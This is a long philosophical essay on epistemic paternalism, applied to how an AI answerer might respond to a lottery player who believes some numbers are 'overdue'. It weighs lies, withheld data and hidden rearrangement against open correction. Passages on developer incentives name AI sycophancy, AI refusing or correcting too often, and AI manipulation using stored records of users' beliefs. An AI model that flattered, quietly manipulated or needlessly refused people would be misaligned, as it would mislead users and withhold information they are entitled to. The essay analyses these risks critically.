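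Bullock gives several examples. American officials have spread false stories about drugs, for instance that marijuana turns people into crazed killers. If these scares kept people off drugs and improved their lives, someone who valued true beliefs only for the sake of wellbeing would have no objection to them, though there is some reason to think they do more harm than good. Doctors have also used placebos, which Bullock says work only if the patient is deceived. That is doubtful, since some trials have found that patients improve even when they know they are taking one. Her other medical examples don't have this problem. Telling patients about a drug's side effects can bring those side effects on, and people with an inflated opinion of themselves may be less prone to depression.

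A defender of epistemic paternalism can accept all of this, as Patrick Bondy does in a chapter that Bernal and Axtell summarise. He treats justified epistemic paternalism as a branch of ordinary paternalism. In his example, a legislator has been avoiding a new report on climate change, and a colleague corners them during a coffee break with a bullet-point summary. Bondy thinks the colleague is justified because the legislator ends up better informed and the public gets better policy.

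This position is reasonable, but someone who takes it can't say that drug scares are wrong because they make people's beliefs worse. They have to object for other reasons, such as that lying is generally wrong or that people lose trust when they find out. Bondy's example is also a weak test of the sovereignty objection, since a legislator's beliefs about the climate affect everyone.

### Daphne and the alignment test

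Even if better beliefs matter in themselves, the defender has to deal with the reasons for leaving people alone, any of which is enough to block an interference under Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment test. Bullock's case against the test begins with Daphne, a patient who believes that any child of hers may have a one in four chance of Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited condition. She takes a genetic test. By the time her doctor has the result, she is pregnant and no longer wants to know, because she intends to take responsibility for the child whatever happens. She grows more and more anxious, but the doctor knows that she doesn't carry the trait and that her worry is unfounded.

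Telling Daphne would override her decision about how to approach motherhood. That is a reason against telling her, so the alignment test forbids it. Bullock thinks the benefits still most likely outweigh the harm, and concludes that the test is too strict.

The doctor's decision might be right for Daphne but still make a bad rule for patients in general. If doctors pass on unwanted results only when the news is good, anyone who has refused their result and hears nothing can infer that the news is bad, so nobody could choose not to know.

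Ahlstrom-Vij could count Daphne among his rare exceptions, but Bullock replies that every case of interfering with a competent adult for that adult's own good is an exception. The adult's sovereignty always counts against the interference, so the interference always fails the test. Calling the test sufficient for justification but not necessary doesn't help, because a sufficient condition is useless if nothing meets it. Defenders could deny that sovereignty matters at all, but Bullock compares this to an opponent of paternalism denying that wellbeing matters. If they admit that sovereignty has some weight, they again have to weigh it against the benefit.

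"Always" is probably too strong, since it seems wrong for mild influences that nobody has refused. As Kitsik notes, someone who asks a stranger for the time couldn't reasonably call a rounded answer a violation of their sovereignty. Bullock's claim also doesn't cover interference that protects other people. Jurors decide what happens to a defendant, and in a later essay that Kitsik quotes, Ahlstrom-Vij says that the welfare of the defendant and the alleged victims trumps any claim the jurors have to be left alone. Croce makes the same point about the biased recruiter, whose right to run his own mind doesn't outweigh the applicants' right to a fair assessment. The sovereignty objection may therefore have little bearing on the jury rule, but it fully applies to the lottery asker, who has refused and whose mistake mostly affects themselves.

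### The sleeper and the conspiracy theorist

Defenders who must weigh better beliefs against sovereignty can take one of three views. They might hold that only better beliefs can outweigh sovereignty, but then teaching people physics could justify overriding them while making them happy could not. They might require a gain in both beliefs and wellbeing, but that would rule out seat-belt laws, which save lives without improving anyone's beliefs. Or they might accept either gain as enough. This third view is the most plausible, but its defenders have to show that better beliefs can outweigh sovereignty even without a gain in wellbeing.

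Bullock doubts that a gain in knowledge alone can justify interfering with a person's mind. Suppose you have no interest in quantum mechanics, and knowing about it would make no difference to your wellbeing. Someone plays you physics lectures while you sleep and has good reason to think you will absorb them. Bullock thinks this is plainly wrong, because your claim to decide what happens to your mind outweighs what you would learn.

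Some invented figures illustrate the problem for veritists. If the lectures raised your confidence in a hundred true claims from 50% to 95%, your squared error would fall by about 0.25 on each claim, or about 25 in total. Withholding a criminal record from a juror who would have treated it as odds of 6 to 1 reduces the juror's squared error by about 0.056. By this measure, the lectures do more than 400 times as much good as the jury rule, yet most people accept the rule and would object to the lectures. The appeal of the jury rule must come largely from what a verdict does to the defendant.

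A veritist could answer that true beliefs count only when they bear on questions the person cares about. Bullock replies that you would be entitled to complain about the secret lectures even if you had wanted to learn quantum mechanics.

Her example is lopsided, though, because facts that don't interest you are about the least valuable knowledge you could gain, and secretly working on a sleeping person is a very invasive way to teach. Someone can agree with her about the sleeper and still think important knowledge could outweigh a small intrusion.

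Croce gives such a case. Sarah grew up in a small community that believes, on made-up evidence, that the CIA was behind the 9/11 attacks and the Kennedy assassination. She moves to the city, befriends Mary, and asks her never to discuss the government or the CIA. Mary overhears a phone call and works out what Sarah believes. Mary then invites Sarah to dinner and shows her the evidence against the theories, along with articles on how closed communities keep out contrary information.

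Croce thinks Mary is justified even if Sarah's life goes worse as a result, with strained family ties and much distress. He relies on another of Feinberg's senses of autonomy, the condition of actually governing oneself. This requires reliability and good judgement, which Sarah lacked when thinking about the government. Mary's interference makes Sarah more autonomous, and so better placed to decide how to live. Croce agrees with Bullock about the sleeper, because knowing some physics wouldn't make anyone more autonomous in this sense.

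The argument depends on which sense of autonomy matters. Making people better at governing themselves doesn't show that anyone had the right to do it without asking. A foreign power that reformed another country's courts might leave that country better governed, but it would still have violated the country's sovereignty. Croce knows that his view requires rejecting sovereignty as an absolute right. He may be right to reject it, and Bullock's verdict on Daphne suggests that she doesn't treat it as absolute either.

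Mary is also open about what she is doing. Sarah can argue back, check the articles or go home. If Mary had secretly changed the settings on Sarah's phone to show her different news, far fewer people would side with Mary, even though Sarah's beliefs might have improved just as much. The method seems to matter at least as much as the size of the benefit.

### Control when open persuasion was possible

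Kitsik's objection concerns a method she calls cognitive engineering, which means deliberately shaping how people form beliefs by using assumptions about how their minds work. In her view, people have grounds to object if they could reasonably see this as a violation of their sovereignty over their own beliefs. She thinks they could when the engineering gives someone else significant control over what they believe and open persuasion, information or teaching was possible instead.

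Open methods count as possible even if they are slower, more expensive or somewhat less effective. The doctor who says that 99% of patients survive an operation could have recommended it outright and explained why. Courts could try to teach jurors about their biases instead of withholding evidence. In another of Kitsik's examples, a government that wants more people to vote could set aside three days for public debate rather than rely on nudges.

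The word "reasonably" limits who can complain. Someone might feel intruded upon when a friend politely challenges their politics with good arguments, but Kitsik doesn't think that feeling gives the friend a reason to stop. But a person can reasonably resent a hidden nudge, and can also reasonably not mind one. The philosopher Neil Levy defends the doctor's framing by arguing that it signals what the doctor recommends and so gives the patient a reason. Kitsik answers that the patient can still object to how much control the doctor took.

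This is a reason against interfering, but other reasons may be stronger. A juror could reasonably see it as a violation when a court withholds evidence, but it could still be unreasonable for the juror to conclude that courts should stop.

Kitsik considers what might outweigh the objection. One suggestion is that chance and dishonest people will shape our beliefs anyway, so someone with good intentions may as well do it too. She is unconvinced, since that person could instead explain how the influence works and let people deal with it themselves. Another suggestion is that many people wouldn't mind. She compares this to hugging strangers without asking, which many people may like but others reasonably regard as a violation, so it seems safer not to assume. Preventing harm to others is a better reason, but the harm has to be specific. The general tendency of false beliefs to spread isn't enough,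 because it would also justify the physics lectures.

Defenders will object to Kitsik's idea of what is possible. In the juror example, explaining the bias leaves jurors with worse beliefs on average than withholding the record does, unless the explanation is very reliable. It seems odd to call such an explanation an alternative way of improving their beliefs. Kitsik grants that education might leave people worse off than withholding would, but she can reply that effectiveness matters later, when we weigh the objection against the benefits. That is consistent, but her test then seldom settles what anyone should do, and she offers contrasting examples but no rule for the weighing.

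Her test is more useful for an AI that answers questions than for a court. Teaching every jury about bias would take time and might fail, with a defendant's freedom at stake. An AI can correct the lottery mistake openly in one sentence, so it has much less excuse for using a hidden method.

### When good arguments are paternalistic

Kitsik treats open persuasion as the respectful alternative. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that it can be paternalistic too. This happens when someone offers reasons because they distrust the other person's ability to find or weigh them, and in doing so conveys that distrust and intrudes on a matter that is the other person's to handle.

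Suppose a woman tells her brother that she has decided to leave a secure job and write a novel, and he sends her three pages on what novelists earn. Every figure is right and he has hidden nothing. But he has assumed she hadn't looked into it, and he has involved himself in a decision she had already made. She might well find this insulting, and Tsai thinks that giving someone reasons sometimes is.

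*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees that such persuasion can be disrespectful, but argues that the wrong lies in going against the person's will rather than in distrusting them. If distrust is the problem, correcting the lottery asker could be insulting even if they never objected. If the problem is acting against someone's will, whether the correction is wrong depends mostly on whether the asker said "don't lecture me", so the same sentence could be fine for one asker and wrong for another.

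Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case falls short of ideal rational persuasion. One could say the same of the brother, who would have done better to ask his sister what she had already considered. The reply defends the claim that persuasion at its best is respectful, but a lot of persuasion falls short of that. A stock correction that an AI gives to thousands of people is more like the brother's three pages than like a conversation.

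Withholding a correction can also show distrust. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, starts from the premise that giving people reasons on moral matters is an essential way of recognising them as rational. If the same is true of factual matters, an AI that leaves out a correction because the asker "wouldn't take it in" also treats them as someone who can't be reasoned with. Tsai's argument is therefore best read as a warning about motive and manner, which still allows telling people that they are wrong.

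### What the critics would allow in the lottery case

None of these critics would object to the bare list, but all of them have grounds to reject the lie that no records of past draws exist, because it controls what the asker believes when an honest answer was available. Bullock's drug example shows how an ordinary paternalist might still defend the lie if it kept a compulsive gambler from ruin. For someone who spends a few pounds a week, the lie would bring little benefit to weigh against the objection.

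The critics also object to the rearranged list, which might pass Ahlstrom-Vij's tests if an experiment showed that it worked. For Kitsik, a successful experiment would if anything strengthen the objection by showing how much control the arrangement gives the AI answerer. An asker who found out about the rearrangement could reasonably say that the answerer should have told them what it thought.

A defender might answer that the asker ruled out open persuasion by saying they didn't want to hear about probability, which left only the hidden method. By that reasoning, people who refused to hear an argument would lose their protection against manipulation, and they could keep it only by listening to every argument. It is more natural to read the refusal as covering any attempt to change the belief, including hidden ones the asker didn't think of.

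These critics would also find it hard to accept withholding the list to improve the asker's beliefs. Kitsik counts suppressing evidence as cognitive engineering, and here the list could have been sent with a correction. Refusing openly and giving the reason would be less controlling, since the asker could argue or look elsewhere. Feinberg holds that refusing people a treatment they have asked for can sometimes violate their sovereignty over their bodies, but he allows for the provider's autonomy, so a patient's right to an operation depends on finding a willing surgeon. If the same applies to requests for information, the asker has a stronger complaint against someone who prevents a willing source from answering than against a source that declines.

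The critics disagree most about the list with one sentence of correction. Kitsik's objection doesn't apply to it, because the sentence is open and the asker is free to reject it. She does regard a doctor who tells patients what they have asked not to hear as a problem case of epistemic paternalism, but of a different kind from the one she criticises. For Bullock, the asker's sovereignty counts against the sentence however politely the AI puts it. Tsai's view depends on whether the sentence conveys distrust, which a warning above the list probably would and a neutral remark after it might not. If the wrong lies in acting against the asker's will, the verdict depends on whether they meant to refuse even a single sentence or only a lecture.

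Higher stakes would divide the critics further. If the asker were spending rent money on "overdue" numbers, Bullock could support the sentence for the same reason she supports telling Daphne, that it would spare the asker serious harm. The pure sovereignty view that Feinberg describes would still rule the sentence out, because the money and the mind would still be the asker's.

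## The objection that the improver may be wrong or too powerful

Someone who gives personal sovereignty no weight can still object that people who try to improve others' beliefs may do it badly. *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (Joshi, 2025) makes this argument and deliberately leaves autonomy out of it. Joshi begins with the example of a murder, but his targets are experts who withhold or oversimplify evidence so that the public will accept, for example, that climate change is severe.

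### The fact that Mustard withholds

Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green. Wadsworth's fingerprints are on the weapon, he has no alibi, and he had a motive, because Green had discovered his insurance fraud and was about to go to the police. There is also some evidence against Scarlett. She had gone through a bitter divorce from Green, and a witness saw her leaving the mansion that evening. The evidence as a whole points to Wadsworth.

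Mustard wants to convince Peacock that Wadsworth is the killer. Peacock already knows about the divorce, and Mustard thinks she makes too much of it, so he tells her everything that counts against Wadsworth and doesn't mention the sighting of Scarlett. Peacock is convinced.

But Peacock knows, and Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works in the insurance business and has gambling debts to pay off soon. If Peacock had also heard about the sighting, she would have worked out that Scarlett was in on Wadsworth's fraud. Mustard has protected one of Peacock's true beliefs but kept her from forming another. Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover, an unintended effect on a person's other beliefs when someone intervenes to correct one belief. He takes the word from economics, where a factory's pollution is a spillover that harms people who never bought its products.

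Whether Peacock ends up better informed depends on how badly she would have misread the sighting. Some invented figures illustrate the range. Her total error is the sum of her squared errors on the two claims, both of which are true.

| What Peacock hears | Her belief that Wadsworth did it | Her belief that Scarlett was in on the fraud | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the sighting | 95% | 20% | 0.64 |
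| The sighting, which she overrates somewhat | 70% | 90% | 0.10 |
| The sighting, which convinces her that Scarlett is the killer | 10% | 90% | 0.82 |

On these figures, withholding the sighting helps only if hearing about it would have pushed her confidence in Wadsworth's guilt below about 20%. Mustard can't see this because he is thinking only about the murder, and on that question withholding improves her belief in every case. The sum treats the two beliefs as equally important, though, and Mustard could reasonably reply that the murder matters more.

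### Knowing the subject and knowing the person

Mustard could be the best detective in the country and still make this mistake. Joshi therefore requires anyone who withholds evidence for another person's benefit to understand every subject the evidence bears on and to have a good idea of that person's total evidence.

He doubts that human experts can often meet either requirement, because expertise is narrow. Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize in chemistry but later claimed, wrongly, that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer. Or suppose a campaigner wins over a conservative climate sceptic by emphasising green jobs. The sceptic may now accept the climate science but also believe, falsely, that climate policy involves no economic sacrifice. The campaigner would need to know economics as well as climate science to foresee that.

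People are also poor judges of what others think. Joshi cites research in which American partisans underestimated how much the other side valued democratic principles such as free and fair elections. In another study, the people most involved in persuading others about politics were more likely to misperceive their opponents' views.

A defender might ask why spillovers shouldn't be good as often as bad. A fact that would have misled Peacock about the murder might also have misled her about other things. Joshi answers that people mostly read evidence correctly. They can see that wet streets are a sign of rain, for example, so taking evidence away from them will usually leave them worse informed. This argument is close to Good's theorem and, like it, fails for someone who misreads a whole class of evidence. Someone who thinks lottery numbers can be due may well make the same mistake about roulette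 wheels, so hiding records of random events from them could have good spillovers. Joshi allows that people can be unreliable on particular questions, but reasoning errors that recur across many subjects are a harder case for him.

He adds a moral reason to worry more about the bad spillovers. Someone who paints a beautiful mural but poisons a lake with the paint is still responsible for poisoning the lake. Similarly, if Peacock has nothing to tell the police about Scarlett and they convict an innocent woman, Mustard is partly to blame.

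Joshi allows for the jury rule because a juror's mistaken beliefs about other matters are unimportant compared with the verdict, and jurors can look up whatever they like after the trial. In other cases, he would rather experts reveal a misleading fact and explain that researchers have already taken it into account.

### Understanding, interests and timing

Someone who adds up errors over more beliefs still assumes that only accuracy matters. Pritchard argues that anyone who wants to improve people's beliefs should also care about understanding, which people gain by using real skill or overcoming a real obstacle. A child whose parents tell him that faulty wiring burned the house down knows the cause but doesn't understand it until he grasps how faulty wiring can start a fire.

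Pritchard is broadly sympathetic to epistemic paternalism, and thinks it is easier to defend when it promotes understanding. But he points out that promoting understanding can conflict with promoting true beliefs. Someone might hide a confusing feature of another person's situation because noticing it would make that person doubt several true things, yet the person may need to notice it to understand the situation. So an improver who makes no factual mistakes can still do harm.

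What helps also varies from person to person and from day to day. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines a reader who goes to a library for books on the Vietnam War. A well-read stranger sees that one book on the shelf is unreliable and, rather than asking her about it, hides it until she has left. This may not help her, because people's interests change as they read. She might have moved on to war photography or to the battles her father fought in, and the bad book might have been a good way into one of those subjects.

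Simpson also draws on the philosopher Jane Friedman, who points out that gathering new information takes time away from thinking through what you already know. There is no obvious general rule for dividing time between the two. A chess coach knows far more than a trainee about openings and endgames, but the trainee may know better whether she can absorb new theory today or should replay some classic games. A coach who asks her will usually teach her more. Simpson therefore argues for consulting people because it helps them learn more, and this argument doesn't depend on whether they have a right to be consulted.

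He accepts that courts may withhold evidence, since the question before a jury doesn't change during the trial. He also grants that Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof test tells people not to interfere when they can't show a likely benefit. Like Joshi, he doesn't dispute the test but gives reasons to think that few interferences outside special settings will pass it.

### What an AI answerer can find out

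An AI answerer meets the first half of Joshi's requirement better than most human experts. It can draw on economics and climate science in the same reply, so it is less likely than a specialist to miss a spillover into a neighbouring field. The second half, knowing the person, is harder because the AI has only what the asker tells it.

Simpson thought the main practical obstacle to consulting people was that nobody could go through online users one by one to learn their interests and temperaments. But an AI answerer already deals with people one at a time. It could ask the lottery player what the list is for, or why they think a number can be due, and adapt its answer to the reply.

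Questions like these can reveal a lot about the belief under discussion, but much less about possible spillovers, which concern matters neither side has raised. If Mustard had asked Peacock what she knew about the murder, she would probably not have mentioned Scarlett's gambling debts, because she had no reason to think they were connected. He could have asked about Scarlett's finances only if he already suspected a connection, and even then the question might have given away what he was hiding. An AI that withholds a fact has the same problem. If it instead discloses the fact and adds a comment, the asker can make the connections without its help.

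Stored memory would help somewhat. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI models still had limited memory, but they expected future models to recall a user's history and preferences over long periods, perhaps years. Such memory would address Simpson's concerns better than Joshi's. A record of past conversations can show what someone keeps coming back to and which explanations they have heard. It won't show what they read in a newspaper or learned from a neighbour, and it may preserve a belief they have since given up. Conversation and memory together might give an AI answerer a fair idea of why someone holds a belief, but not the person's total evidence.

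A detailed record of what someone believes and why would also make it easier to manipulate them, and experiments have found that AI systems can shift people's political views. An AI answerer that came close to meeting Joshi's requirement would therefore have a lot of power over the people whose beliefs it had recorded.

### Who controls the improver

Ahlstrom-Vij himself hesitates to let even a well-meaning government control the media and the schools. One good reason is that powers outlast the purposes they are granted for. Bernal and Axtell put the general problem as "Who is watching the watchmen?" In *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, Aird (2022) imagines a government that gains the power to remove misinformation during a pandemic and uses it well. Soon afterwards the government becomes corrupt and uses the same power to silence journalists who report the corruption. It is no longer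 practising epistemic paternalism, because it isn't trying to improve anyone's beliefs, but it has the power only because it once was.

Aird's puzzle is that only governments and large companies can interfere with inquiry on a large scale, and neither can be relied on to serve people's epistemic interests. Governments have manipulated evidence to justify wars. Companies have duties to their shareholders, and Aird predicts that when these duties conflict with users' epistemic interests, companies will always put shareholders first. That prediction is too strong, since a company can also lose customers by misleading them, but the conflict is a good reason not to take a company's word that it is interfering for its users' benefit.

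The developer of an AI answerer has interests that could distort its replies. If the developer earns more when people come back, it has a reason to make the AI agreeable and leave their mistakes alone. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear, among the harms that developers can cause without intending to. A developer that fears bad publicity has a reason to make the AI correct people or refuse requests too often. A lottery player can't tell from the reply whether concern for their beliefs or for the company's revenue shaped it.

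### Mistakes that everyone shares

Even a well-meaning developer will make mistakes, and a popular AI repeats them to everyone who asks. Suppose eleven friends each put the same yes-or-no question to a different adviser. Each adviser is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the friends go with the majority answer, they will be wrong only about once in 3,400 questions.

Now suppose they all ask the same AI, which is right 98% of the time and gives them all the same answer. Each friend is now wrong once in fifty questions instead of once in ten. But comparing answers no longer reveals mistakes, so the group is also wrong once in fifty questions, nearly seventy times as often as before. The difference is smaller in practice, because human advisers learn from the same books and people can consult more than one AI. Still, a source can be more accurate than those it replaces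 while leaving a community less able to notice its errors.

Recent work describes how this could grow. Yang and colleagues argue that AI systems and people can learn from each other's output in loops that narrow the range of ideas both draw on, and that this is already making views more uniform. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks an AI about a routine grocery choice, comes to rely on standards that friends have also picked up from AI, and ends up with the same habits as everyone else. The example illustrates a possible mechanism without measuring it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) adds that authority may become concentrated in the companies that provide the models, and that outsiders may be unable to audit it.

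People's understanding could suffer even when an AI's answers are right. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable AI answers give people less reason to work out why something is true, and that a society in which many people stop doing so becomes less able to produce well-founded knowledge. This is Pritchard's concern applied to a whole population. The randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) give some support to the part about individuals. People who had AI help gave up sooner and did worse when they later worked without it. However, help with a task differs from a one-sentence correction, and a correction that gives its reason might encourage someone to think.

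### Silence at scale

Defenders of epistemic paternalism can reply that a popular AI answerer influences large numbers of people whatever it does. Suppose a million people who believe in due numbers ask for the list, and the AI sends it without comment. In the invented figures used earlier, the bare list raises an asker's confidence in the false belief from 80% to 90%, and their squared error from 0.64 to 0.81. The developer has then made a million people's beliefs less accurate, and can't escape responsibility by saying it left them alone.

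Critics of information control accept part of this. Simpson calls it "a vain hope" that truth will win out unaided in a world of global media empires and social networks. Aird notes that societies roughly left individuals to correct one another during the Covid-19 pandemic, when misinformation spread widely. Aird also cites a study in which sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75% after the company banned fake news sites from advertising. Yang and colleagues think AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier technology, though not by default.

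The reply shows that saying nothing isn't always the safe choice. It gives no reason to prefer hidden interference to open interference, but the argument from shared error helps to decide between them. If an AI answerer sends a million people a mistaken correction, some will know enough to spot the mistake and complain, whereas hardly anyone will be able to notice if it quietly leaves something out. An open refusal falls in between, because people know that something was withheld but can't judge whether the reason was sound.

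### Withholding the lottery list

Withholding the list probably already failed Ahlstrom-Vij's tests, and Joshi's argument adds a drawback that is easy to overlook. Records of past draws are evidence about whether the lottery is fair, as well as about whether numbers can be due. In a fair draw of 6 balls from 49, the chance that at least one number has missed all of the last hundred draws is about 1 in 10,000. Such a gap in the list would be strong evidence of a missing ball or a faulty record, and would suggest that the absent number was less likely than the others to come up next, which is the opposite of what the asker believes.

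An asker who had read that the operator recently replaced its equipment might put the two facts together, as Peacock would have done. The AI would not know that the asker had read this. Most lists will show nothing unusual and most players aren't checking for faults, so the expected loss from withholding a list is small, but the expected benefit is small too because the list is available on many websites.

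The asker can also use the list to discover the mistake without help. They could note the six most overdue numbers and count how often they come up in the next fifty draws. They should expect about 37 appearances, the same as for any other six numbers. Few people would bother, and a determined believer might explain the result away, but someone who ran the test would gain the kind of understanding that Pritchard values. An AI that withheld the list would deprive the asker of the data needed for this test.

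A judge who withholds a criminal record can argue that the verdict matters more than anything else the jurors might have learned, and that the restriction ends with the trial. A developer that withheld lists of overdue numbers could make neither argument. Its rule would have no end date and would also apply to teachers who wanted the lists for a lesson on this mistake. Share prices and crime figures also mislead some readers, so a developer that applied the same reasoning consistently would decide who could see much accurate public information.

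## Views that allow influence by open reasons or prior consent

Some philosophers judge an attempt to change someone's beliefs by how it works. They think it may be acceptable if it gives the person a reason or if the person agreed to it beforehand. They would not let a developer decide what people see, but they would not require it to leave every belief alone either.

### Frames as recommendations

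A nudge steers people by changing how a choice looks to them, without removing any options. For example, an employer nudges new staff by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out. Supporters and critics have mostly agreed that nudges bypass reasoning, meaning they change what people do without giving them a reason. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2021) argues that most nudges do give reasons.

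Levy's argument relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about what other evidence supports. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The disagreement shows that somebody made a mistake, without showing where, so both should become less confident. A recommendation is also higher-order evidence, because it is evidence of what someone else thinks the facts support. Levy thinks that people usually treat a nudge as an implicit recommendation, and that they are usually right to. Employees tend to assume that a default pension plan reflects expert opinion. If the default put 98% of their salary into the pension, they would conclude that whoever drew up the contract was incompetent.

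The same reasoning applies to the doctor who says "99% survive" instead of "1% die". Levy argues that the choice of description carries information about the speaker, so a patient who would agree after one description and refuse after the other need not be irrational. People who think highly of a research team, for instance, are more likely to describe it by its success rate than by its failure rate. A patient who hears the survival rate therefore learns something about the doctor's opinion. People don't usually think it irrational to pick a restaurant because a friend recommended it, although the recommendation doesn't change the food.

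Levy adds that people weigh these cues against whatever else they know. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, but only among voters who have no real preference or know little about the candidates. In another study, 54% of lung specialists who read about a patient ordered a scan. When the researchers told other specialists that a scan had already been ordered, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers attributed this to bias, but Levy thinks the specialists were sensibly deferring to a colleague on a difficult question.

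In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann thinks this view overestimates how much people respond to reasons when they are nudged. They often keep a default because changing it takes effort, and they avoid an option described as a loss because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. In a reply to Levy and other critics, Grundmann (2021) imagines a supermarket that tells customers it arranged its shelves at random. Nobody is now recommending the products at eye level, but customers would probably still buy slightly more of them. He also argues that defaults affect organ donation more than explicit appeals from doctors and politicians do, which would be odd if a default were only a weak recommendation. But he grants that many nudges could work as Levy describes, and he calls his verdict tentative. A review he cites found that implicit recommendation was one of the two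 main mechanisms behind default effects, so he and Levy are probably each right about some nudges.

The supermarket example suggests a way to test Levy's explanation that the doctor's wording works as a recommendation. Researchers could tell patients that a coin toss decided whether they heard "99% survive" or "1% die". If the wording still affects their choice, it isn't working as a recommendation. If the effect disappears, Levy's explanation looks more plausible.

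Grundmann argues that even a nudge that gives no reason might produce knowledge. In his example, members of a political party ignore overwhelming evidence that their leader committed a murder because they are so loyal to him. The court's public relations manager releases photographs that make the leader look ugly and suspicious, and most members come to believe that he is guilty. Grundmann thinks they could know this, because the manager knows the truth, wants them to know it and reliably steers them towards it. He admits that this depends on a disputed theory that knowledge needs only a safe method, not evidence that the believer responds to. He also leaves open whether anyone should nudge people this way. If the members found out about the photographs, they would have good reason to feel tricked, even though their leader is guilty.

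None of this answers Kitsik's objection that a nudge can give a reason and still take too much control, since a patient who hears only "99% survive" may not realise there is a recommendation to question. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, adds that people can reason well while someone is nudging them, but that this is itself a danger, because a designer can rely on their good reasoning to lead them to the designer's ends. Levy's argument therefore answers the objection that nudges bypass reasoning, but not the objection that they give the designer too much control.

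### Fitting the message to the audience

A communicator can also give reasons openly but choose the reasons, or the person who delivers them, to suit the audience. McKenna's *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy* starts from a tension that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson identified, which is that policy in a democracy should follow the scientific evidence but also needs broad public acceptance, and many people reject some of the evidence. More education doesn't reliably help. Levy cites research in which better-educated Republicans were less likely than other Republicans to accept the scientific consensus on climate change.

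McKenna has therefore defended communicating science through people and values the audience already trusts. In the example Kitsik takes from his work, people hear the evidence from members of their own political party. McKenna holds that this can be a justified form of epistemic paternalism, provided it works.

There is a good argument that a trusted messenger also supplies evidence. Grundmann describes an example of Levy's in which Fox News reports that the stories about Barack Obama's birthplace were fabricated. A source that reports something against its own interest probably has strong evidence for it.

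Invented figures can illustrate how much the source of a report can matter. Suppose a newspaper that opposes a politician would report a scandal about him 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. A newspaper that supports him would report it 60% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. A reader who starts 50% sure that the scandal is true should become about 61% sure after reading the opposing paper's report, or about 92% sure after reading the supportive paper's.

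The friendly report is strong evidence only because the paper would seldom print it if it were false. If a campaign hires a party member to read a script, and would have done so whatever the facts were, the speaker's party membership is no longer evidence that the message is true. The audience will still treat it as evidence, so fitting the message to them becomes an interference they could reasonably resent. An AI can properly tell a conservative user about a conservative politician who accepts climate science, but if it pretended to be a conservative itself, it would be fabricating evidence.

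Appeals to values need a similar test. A farmer who doubts climate change may care about rainfall and harvests, and a scientist who talks about those gives the farmer relevant evidence. But suppose the scientist praises nuclear power to free-market conservatives, expecting them to become less hostile to the idea of global warming. Whether nuclear power is a good remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming, so they have gained no reason to believe that it is.

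One defence of this, drawn from Grundmann's critics Matheson and Joly Chock, is that a nudge may remove a bias and let people respond to evidence they had been resisting. Grundmann doubts that nudges usually work like this. The defence also requires the scientist to present the evidence afterward, since an audience that accepts warming only because it likes nuclear power has replaced one bias with another. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, asks both which persuasive strategies are effective and when the change they produce is rational. The nuclear power message could be effective without producing a rational change.

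The philosopher of science Stephen John goes further in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), where he argues that scientists who address the public may not be bound by norms of transparency, openness, sincerity and honesty. His argument about openness starts from the premise that many people misunderstand how science works. In 2009, for example, hackers published emails between climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. This disclosure gave misleading evidence to readers who expected scientists never to argue about how to present their data. They could mistake ordinary scientific work for fraud and stop trusting sound findings.

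One can make a similar case about sincerity. A scientist on a public panel may privately doubt a well-established result. Her audience relies more on the field's findings than on her hunches, so she may serve them better by reporting the established result.

John's argument resembles Goldman's about juries, but it applies to the whole public and isn't tied to a particular decision. Hiding ordinary disagreements among scientists limits what people can find out, so it is clearly an interference, and it may lose more trust than it preserves if people discover it. The argument is also weaker for an AI than for a scientist with thirty seconds on the news, because an AI asked about the emails has room to explain why researchers write to each other like that. It can also report a consensus sincerely by making clear that it is reporting a consensus.

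### Questions in place of conclusions

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) wants AI systems to help people reach their own conclusions. He worries that if AI frames enough of people's decisions, their lives will follow priorities that didn't come from them. People would also find it hard to hold anyone accountable for nudges tailored to each person. If an AI shows one person a health warning but not their neighbour, the two have no shared experience to complain about.

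His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions about a subject and then lets them answer. A student may never find out what the tutor thinks. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers had proposed something similar for ethics in 2020, an AI assistant that would ask people Socratic questions about their moral judgements and let them reach their own conclusions.

To explain why this should preserve autonomy, Koralus uses a notion he calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if no question in an appropriate range would lead the person to change it. Suppose you think knowledge is justified true belief, and someone asks whether you know the time when you read it from a stopped watch that happens to be right. Most people decide that they don't, and so come to doubt the definition. Koralus thinks this change of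 view belongs to them, whether the question came from a tutor or an AI, because they reached it using their own judgement.

He expects people only to respond to relevant questions when these arise, not to go looking for every question that might change their minds. Someone having a lovely dinner with friends, for example, needn't wonder whether there is a better dinner elsewhere.

But questions can steer people as much as assertions can. Suppose an issue has six considerations, three on each side, and each doubles the odds for its side. Someone who thinks about all six should end up at 50%. If a tutor's questions bring to mind only the three on one side, the person will end up at odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%, without the tutor having asserted anything. The person may also feel that the conclusion is entirely their own and see less need to check it than if the tutor had made an assertion they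 could disagree with.

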